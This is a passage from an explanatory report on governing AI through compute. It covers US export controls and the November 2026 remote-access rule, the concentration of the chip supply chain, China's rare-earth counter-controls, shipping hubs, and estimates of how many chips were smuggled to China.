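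A case at Microsoft suggests how much a cloud provider can learn about a customer from business records alone. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The following month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that a review had supported parts of the report and that the company had disabled some services to the unit. Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, including records of the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft could test the allegation using records it already had, but it took journalists to raise it.

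### Buying and renting under American law

American export controls long covered AI chips but not remote use of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, said in 2009 that they did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

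The gap mattered more as the chip rules tightened. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this applies even when the buyer is elsewhere. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore could not buy such chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a nearby data centre. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese AI company iFlyTek rented access to restricted Nvidia chips through third parties.

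In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal drew on a 2021 executive order about malicious use of the cloud and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, removing the main legal basis for the duty to report AI training.

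The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set terms for selling certain chips to China. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in April 2025, would let BIS control remote access, as it already does exports and transfers within a foreign country. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The law firm Latham & Watkins says that new chip controls had drawn attention to the perceived gap in the bureau's powers and helped the bill pass. As Baker McKenzie, another law firm, explains, the government would first have to find that use of an item could pose "a serious risk" to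 national security or foreign policy, so the bill would not require a licence for all foreign use of American cloud services.

The Remote Access Security Act has been referred to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step recorded by Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker. The Senate also has its own version, S. 3519. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

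### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department acted without the new statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, meaning it applied at once and the public could comment afterwards. The bureau still licenses the chip rather than the rental of computing power, but the licence now depends on who will use the chip remotely.

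Under US export law, anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced AI chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go to a data centre that gives certain companies direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to check.

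The duty also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre begins serving such companies on this scale after receiving its chips, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must obtain a licence. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership.

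Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports a size threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The count covers a single data centre or several networked to operate as one.

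This threshold measures the computing capacity a customer can use, whereas the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order measure the work done with it. A provider knows how many chips it has rented out and need not work out whether they are training a model. The threshold is also low. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers much computing that could never produce a frontier model in a useful time, though BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes less computing.

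The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This exemption brings back the problem that the threshold avoids, because an invoice cannot show whether a chip is ranking products or training a language model. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the exemption comes with reporting and due-diligence conditions, and how well these work will depend largely on what evidence BIS accepts.

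The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

The new remote-access control concerns overseas data centres. It leaves open the case of a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, where the chips are not exported. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as an attempt to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export control, which would probably require KYC-style checks.

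### Why the rule came when it did

The rule's timing owed much to a scandal at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down days earlier after reports that included his relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Reports also said that she had helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Justice Department's public statement on its Megaspeed investigation alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials, according to EconoTimes.

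But the policy predated the scandal, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as long awaited and suggested that it could help the department answer its critics. On 12 November, a group of senators urged Commerce to address remote access. The department issued the rule four days later, as President Trump left for a meeting with President Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicted that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

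The drafting was also unusual, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which must interpret and enforce the rule, did not write it. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

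### Objections and replies

Customers worry first about privacy. A provider that must know who owns each large customer will collect passports, corporate records and contracts, and may feel pressure to inspect the customer's work. The largest providers also develop AI models, so they would be gathering information about competitors. The best solution is for providers to collect as little as possible. Ownership and chip counts are enough to apply the November threshold, and neither requires access to a customer's data. This works less well for the recommender exemption, which depends on what the customer is doing. An outside auditor could check claims to the exemption without giving the provider the details.

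Resellers are harder to deal with because a data centre's records end with its direct customer, which may rent the chips to another company. The November rule covers indirect access and indirect ownership, and the broad meaning of knowledge discourages wilful ignorance. But a provider that asks honest questions can still receive false answers. Banks have the same difficulty with correspondent accounts. The 2024 proposal was stricter in one respect because it would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks, so someone would have had to identify the customer at every step.

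American law also reaches foreign clouds, because the rule applies to anyone who runs American chips. A Malaysian company that uses them is covered even if it has no other American connection. Building the chips into foreign-made equipment makes no difference, since the rule sets no minimum share of American content. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. These controls work only while foreign data centres want American chips. A cloud built on Chinese chips is outside the rule. Strict enforcement gives customers a reason to prefer one, as does the wider push for nationally controlled "sovereign" clouds.

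A related complaint is that these controls burden lawful businesses. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the Remote Access Security Act and a similar bill would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as abroad. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) expects cloud companies to need closer customer checks and records of individual transactions. A size threshold spares small customers most of this, but a provider still has to establish who owns every large customer to find the few of concern, so lawful customers bear part of the burden.

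Enforcement is the weakest point. Bank supervisors have regularly examined KYC programmes for decades, while BIS is mainly a licensing and investigating agency with no comparable practice of examining data centres. The Megaspeed case gives some idea of how quickly BIS works. According to EconoTimes, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and visited a site in Singapore that June, after which the Justice Department took the lead. Nearly a year and a half later, members of Congress were still asking whether officials had mishandled the case.

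The threshold of about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer and faster models, gives BIS many more operators to watch than a threshold of tens of thousands of chips would. That weakens any reply from supporters that large clusters are expensive, conspicuous and far fewer in number than banks. A higher threshold would let BIS examine each operator properly, but it would exclude clusters large enough to run advanced models or train smaller ones. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way linked data centres count towards it as issues for industry to raise.

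## The supply chain for AI chips

Cloud providers can refuse to rent out AI chips, but far fewer companies can make the chips than can run a data centre. Almost every advanced AI chip outside China comes from the factories of one company, most of them in Taiwan. Governments can therefore exercise control at the manufacturing stage, which developers find very hard to avoid. The same concentration leaves nearly all of those developers vulnerable to disruption at a few sites.

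### From a design to a server

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers describe a new chip in design software, which turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Nvidia sends the layout to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. For the finest layers, it uses lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, made by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second. TSMC then cuts each wafer into logic dies, the parts that do the calculations.

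The dies need very fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another so that data can move in and out more quickly. TSMC mounts logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Other companies fit the finished chips into servers and add power supplies, cooling and network connections.

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips and that a new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Most other stages of the supply chain are also highly concentrated.

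| Stage | Leading suppliers | Approximate share | Rough time to build a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | Nvidia: well over half of AI computing power sold (2025) | 2–3 years for a chip, longer for the software that runs on it |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Three quarters of world sales between them (2025) | Probably a decade |
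| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Probably more than a decade |
| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | TSMC: 90% of the most advanced chips | 2–4 years for an experienced company |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all between them; SK Hynix over half (2025) | Several years for a new plant |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly every major AI chip | 1–2 years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Foxconn: about 40%, by its own account (2025) | Months to a year |

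Nobody has ever replaced ASML, the Dutch company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so the estimate of how long that would take is based on ASML's own history. ASML shipped prototype EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin mass production with EUV until about 2019. A rival would also have to replace ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors. In fabrication, money and machines are not enough to catch up with TSMC, since Samsung and Intel have had both for years without taking much of its most advanced business.

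Chip design is becoming less concentrated because the large cloud companies now design their own chips. This has done little to reduce dependence on TSMC, since most of Nvidia's competitors are waiting for the same manufacturing capacity. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's most advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip unit has obtained more of it.

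### What limits output in 2026

In 2024 and 2025 the most common limit on new AI computing was electricity for data centres. CNAS found that by May 2026 the tightest limit was the supply of chips, above all logic wafers and memory. TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometre chips, which include Nvidia's and Google's newest processors, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run at around 100% or more, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Customers have already booked the next generation, 2-nanometre chips, through 2028.

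Memory is similarly scarce. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard memory, so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. Packaging had been the worst bottleneck in 2023 and was easing by May. Even so, a packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million. In September, Chen found that packaging was still in short supply, as were both of TSMC's newest generations.

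In April, TSMC's chief executive did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027. By October, the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and found chipmaking equipment scarce too, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean report on its earnings call. TSMC is spending $60–64 billion on new capacity this year. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the same call, lists 13 advanced factories and packaging plants that TSMC will build in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. About 70% of the new plants will therefore be in Taiwan, where most of its existing plants are. A 3-nanometre plant that TSMC announced in October should start production in the first half of 2028.

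Chipmakers had reasons not to build sooner. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated overbuilding bankrupted most of them, leaving three. During the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting chips, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle plants. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as AI spending grew rapidly. The memory makers became hubs largely by outlasting their rivals, whereas the hubs in Barabási and Albert's model grow by attracting newcomers.

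### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) was the first full statement of why governments might regulate AI through its hardware. People can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models without losing the use of them, but chips are physical objects in limited supply. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated. A government could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules.

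Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. The biggest sites have become more conspicuous since 2024, and five American companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Including cooling and other equipment, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a cluster of 30,000 needs about 42 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. But the 760 or so H100s at the threshold of the November 2026 rule need only about one megawatt, which is unremarkable for a commercial site. To detect clusters that small, a government will have to rely more on sales records and customer checks than on power use.

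Compute is excludable because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public. In practice, exclusion has had mixed results. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source's estimate to Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That announcement left the companies' status ambiguous, although later guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said such sales already required a licence. The estimate comes from one person, but if it is even roughly right, sellers shipped a very large number of chips they could have withheld, because the law was unclear. Smuggling and remote access weaken exclusion further.

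Compute can also be measured, but officials have struggled to choose the right measure. The American limits of October 2022 combined a chip's calculating speed with the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chip to China as the H800, which kept nearly all of its calculating power for AI. After BIS dropped the connection test in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which calculated slowly but had fast memory. As CNAS points out, memory speed affects how well a chip runs a finished model, so the H20 was well suited to inference. Designers can use any published limit to work out how powerful a chip they can still sell. Counting operations also measures only what goes into a model, and Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of their approach because better methods get more out of the same chips.

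The concentration of supply has held up best. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend have failed to find another supplier, and TSMC has reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. China's chip industry is the main exception, although its output remains limited in quantity and quality. Concentration could make some controls quite cheap to run. For instance, CNAS proposes restricting HBM sales to approved chip designers, since only a handful of companies worldwide have a legitimate need to buy it separately.

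### How American law reaches foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Under this rule, TSMC may need the US government's permission to deliver a chip to a Chinese customer, even if it made the chip in Taiwan on a Dutch lithography machine.

Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC. Whether TSMC needs a licence from BIS depends on how the chip is made, what it is and who will receive it. The rule covers the chip if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Chips from every advanced foundry meet this test, because these foundries etch and inspect wafers with machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A phone processor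 for a Japanese company would normally need no licence, but a Chinese company's AI chip does if it exceeds the performance limit. If TSMC shipped the chip without a licence, the United States could fine it and cut it off from the machines, spare parts and software it needs to operate.

Farrell and Newman's first condition for using a hub was jurisdiction over it. The rule creates that jurisdiction from a dependence further up the supply chain. The United States used it against the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2023 BIS applied a version of the rule to 13 entities, comprising two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that foundries now need a licence before sending them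 chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the method to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted similar controls after American lobbying. The United States evidently preferred cooperation with these equipment-making countries to a legal dispute.

A foundry may not know who its customer is. In 2024 analysts found dies made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI processors, although Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC for four years. Another Chinese company had apparently placed the order. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome this presumption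 when BIS has not approved the designer. The rule also keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### American policy since 2022

The controls began on 7 October 2022 with limits on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later, and the December 2024 rule added HBM. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled the parameters of some advanced closed models as well as hardware. After it formally ended in November 2026, the controls applied mainly to hardware.

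Policy on sales to China has reversed more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It relented in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this change into effect the next month.

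Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews each application individually, instead of presuming that it will refuse, if the chip scores below 21,000 in total processing performance and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and qualifies. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, at around 36,000, do not. The exporter must certify that:

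- sales to China will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American users;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's shipments within the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples in the United States before export.

BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

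CNAS doubts that any exporter could honestly give the assurance about foundry capacity, since all AI chips draw on the same limited supply. In March 2026, while H200 sales were stalled, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which American companies had already ordered. The two chips compete more directly for memory and packaging than for logic dies, because the H200's dies use an older process, so the trade-off is not one for one. Supporters of sales reply that American chips keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and slow the growth of Chinese rivals. CNAS answers that Beijing is spending billions on domestic chips regardless of American sales. That spending makes it hard to believe that sales would preserve dependence for long.

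In July 2026, more Chinese buyers had US licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were negligible and officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Sales then reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast even though it still had American approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

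### China's counter-controls

China controls chokepoints of its own. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other products. These magnets are used in electric cars, missiles and the precision motors in chipmaking machines. China also produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips.

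Chinese restrictions have closely followed American ones. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on HBM, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Ford had to stop a plant in Chicago for about a week that May because it was short of rare-earth magnets. The United States responded with restrictions, including on sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted them in July after China agreed to speed up its licences.

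A larger exchange followed in the autumn. At the end of September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later, China announced that it would control even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a method very similar to the American foreign direct product rule. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in October, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its October controls for the same period.

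China has since extended its waivers under the truce by only two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported on 9 November. The waivers cover five rare earths and some processing technology, while the April 2025 licensing requirements for seven others remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until 27 January 2027, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China still forbids sales of dual-use goods to American military users.

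Controls on rare earths take effect faster than controls on chips. A car factory can run out of magnets within weeks, while a country that loses access to new AI chips can keep using those it has. But building a rare-earth refinery is much easier than reproducing EUV lithography, so China's advantage will probably fade sooner if other countries are willing to pay for plants.

The most worrying part of this history for AI oversight is that both governments traded away controls they had justified on security grounds. Governments could do the same with a limit on dangerous AI development that relied on chip supply, and developers would have reason to expect the limit to be temporary.

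### One site, nearly every developer

On 3 April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. TSMC evacuated some of its chip factories, restored more than 70% of its equipment within ten hours and estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, or $92 million. A weaker earthquake in January 2025, closer to its factories in Tainan, cost it about NT$5.3 billion. Each loss was less than 1% of TSMC's revenue for the quarter, which suggests that its factories withstand earthquakes of this kind well.

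Power failures can do more harm, because an interruption ruins wafers mid-production. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas overwhelmed the electricity grid, and Samsung had to shut its factory in Austin. The factory took more than a month to return to normal, at a cost of 300–400 billion won (roughly $270–360 million). TSMC's best-known cyber incident, in August 2018, was an accident. A variant of the WannaCry virus entered its network with the software for a new machine and stopped production at several plants for up to three days. TSMC initially expected to lose about 3% of that quarter's revenue.

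A war over Taiwan is a much greater danger. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that it would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output, with the loss of chips a major part. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Both figures depend heavily on assumptions about unprecedented events. The second also predates most of the AI boom, so it probably understates the cost today. CNAS cites an estimate of the losses from an actual chip shortage, which cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021, when unfinished cars sat in factory lots waiting for chips that cost a few dollars each.

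A shortage makes all of these risks worse. A factory running at 70% of capacity can later make up production lost in a disruption, but one that runs at 100% and postpones maintenance cannot. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD would all lose output in such a disruption, and none could turn to another supplier of similar size.

The effect on AI developers would be slower than that of a cloud outage, because chips already in data centres would keep working, but it could still be large. CNAS reports that production of AI computing power is more than tripling each year. If it exactly triples and no chips retire, each year's production is twice everything made before it (for example, 9 units after 3 + 1 + ⅓ + …, which add up to 4.5). A year without production would leave the world with a third of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had. A government that cut off new chips to restrain AI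 would likewise greatly slow the growth of computing power, but it would not stop anyone from using the chips they already own.

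## Ports, freight routes and chip smuggling

Finished AI chips travel through the same freight network as other goods, often first to a server factory and then to a data centre. A failure at one of the network's very large hubs can delay both data-centre construction and the supply of materials to chip factories. But these hubs are rather poor places to catch smuggled chips, because the chips are a tiny part of what passes through them.

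### Why freight passes through hubs

Suppose 20 ports each send 100 containers a week to each of the others. Direct services would need 190 routes, each carrying 100 containers a week in each direction. If all the containers change ships at a separate central port, 20 routes are enough, and each carries 1,900 containers a week in each direction. These busier routes can use larger ships, which cost much less per container, and the saving usually outweighs the longer journey and extra handling.

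Shanghai handled about 55 million standard container units in 2025, and Singapore nearly 45 million, most of which only changed ships there. Ten shipping lines control roughly 85% of the world's container capacity. Geography also concentrates traffic in narrow passages, some easier to avoid than others. The Suez Canal carried about 30% of container traffic until attacks in the Red Sea, from late 2023, drove most lines to sail around Africa, which adds ten days or more. Ships can leave the Persian Gulf only through the Strait of Hormuz.

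Air cargo has hubs for the same reasons. Hong Kong's airport, the busiest for cargo, handled about 5 million tonnes in 2025, nearly all of it through a few terminal operators. Aircraft carry less than 1% of world trade by weight but about a third by value.

AI chips usually travel by air because they are small and very valuable. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and, at $25,000 a chip, holds $200,000 worth of processors. The transformers, generators and cooling equipment for a data centre are much heavier and mostly go by sea, so a port closure can delay a data centre even after its chips have arrived.

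### When a hub stops

On 27 June 2017, malware known as NotPetya disabled computers at Maersk, then the world's largest container line. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, whose main target was Ukraine. Maersk's ships and cranes still worked, but the company had lost access to its records of what was in each container and where it should go. It could not take online bookings, and 17 of its 76 terminals were seriously disrupted. Trucks queued outside ports on several continents.

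Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Its chairman later said that staff had limited the fall in volume to 20% by working by hand. The company estimated its losses at $250–300 million. This good recovery is weak evidence about a worse case, because Maersk's competitors kept running and could take some of its cargo.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 affected chipmaking more directly. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, commercial traffic through the strait almost stopped. Qatar, which had been producing about a third of the world's helium, lost its sea route, and Iranian strikes halted production at its main gas plant. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. It is hard to stockpile because the liquid slowly boils off, even in insulated containers. South Korea, which makes most of the world's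 high-bandwidth memory, had bought around two thirds of its helium from Qatar.

Helium prices rose sharply, but SK Hynix said it had stocks and other suppliers, and TSMC did not expect a notable effect. In May, CNAS still identified factory capacity as the main limit on chip output. Large chipmakers can apparently cope with losing one major source of helium for some months, at least when they can outbid other users.

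### What customs can see and stop

A company that exports AI servers from the United States files an electronic declaration listing the goods, their value, the buyer and the destination. The airline or shipping line sends a cargo list to customs in the country of arrival. Officials can compare these records with lists of restricted buyers and with earlier shipments, and they can hold, open or seize suspicious shipments. BIS can also carry out an end-use check, in which it visits the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be.

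Customs has some power to monitor and block shipments, but it relies heavily on what senders declare because officers physically examine only a few percent of containers. International product codes also put AI servers in the same broad categories as ordinary computers, so an honest declaration may not reveal that a shipment contains controlled chips.

The records become much less useful after the first sale. Suppose an American company lawfully ships servers to a buyer in Malaysia, who resells them. American law still restricts where they can go, but the next shipment appears in Malaysian records, and a sale within Malaysia may not appear in any customs record. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explained in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS could not reliably tell where chips ended up after their initial export. BIS now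 requires licences for Malaysia and four other countries, which adds a check before that export, and technical tracking could add one afterwards.

Customs data can still reveal signs of smuggling that no single declaration would show. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so importers there may have had less reason to hide the goods than exporters did.

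The gap of more than six to one is large enough to justify an investigation, but it does not prove smuggling. Trading partners' figures often disagree, for instance because one country records where goods were made and the other records where they were last shipped from.

### How many chips have reached China?

Estimates of chip smuggling vary enormously because analysts can count only discovered cases. For an early estimate, published in June 2025, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) called this data "patchy and likely unreliable". The researchers combined it with press reports in a probabilistic model. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand,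 with a median of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 in two ways. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left lawful supply chains, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s in computing power. Epoch reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling. As a simplified example, suppose half the alleged chips arrived and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling. The total would be

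300,000 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 600,000.

Nobody knows what share of the total investigators found. The total would be 1.5 million if they found 10%, and 250,000 if they found 60%. Epoch uses a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second method starts from vendors in China. Epoch assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024. For example, around 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would total 120,000. Epoch then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

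For the whole period, the first method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch combines them into the estimate in the last row of the table below. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, produced a similar figure. All of these numbers come from Epoch's comparison.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
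| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share assumptions as well as news reports. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch borrowed much of its seller model from CNAS. Two cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged chips in Epoch's first method. One is a set of criminal charges that no court has yet tested. The other concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. American prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed.

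Even so, smuggling is unlikely to have been trivial. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3% of the world's, roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. The figures do not show who holds the chips. Some sellers dealt in dozens of chips, which would be of little use for training a frontier model, but the largest alleged schemes involved tens of thousands.

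The controls still had some effect on price. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges, so a Chinese developer with a fixed budget would get fewer of them.

### What prosecutors allege

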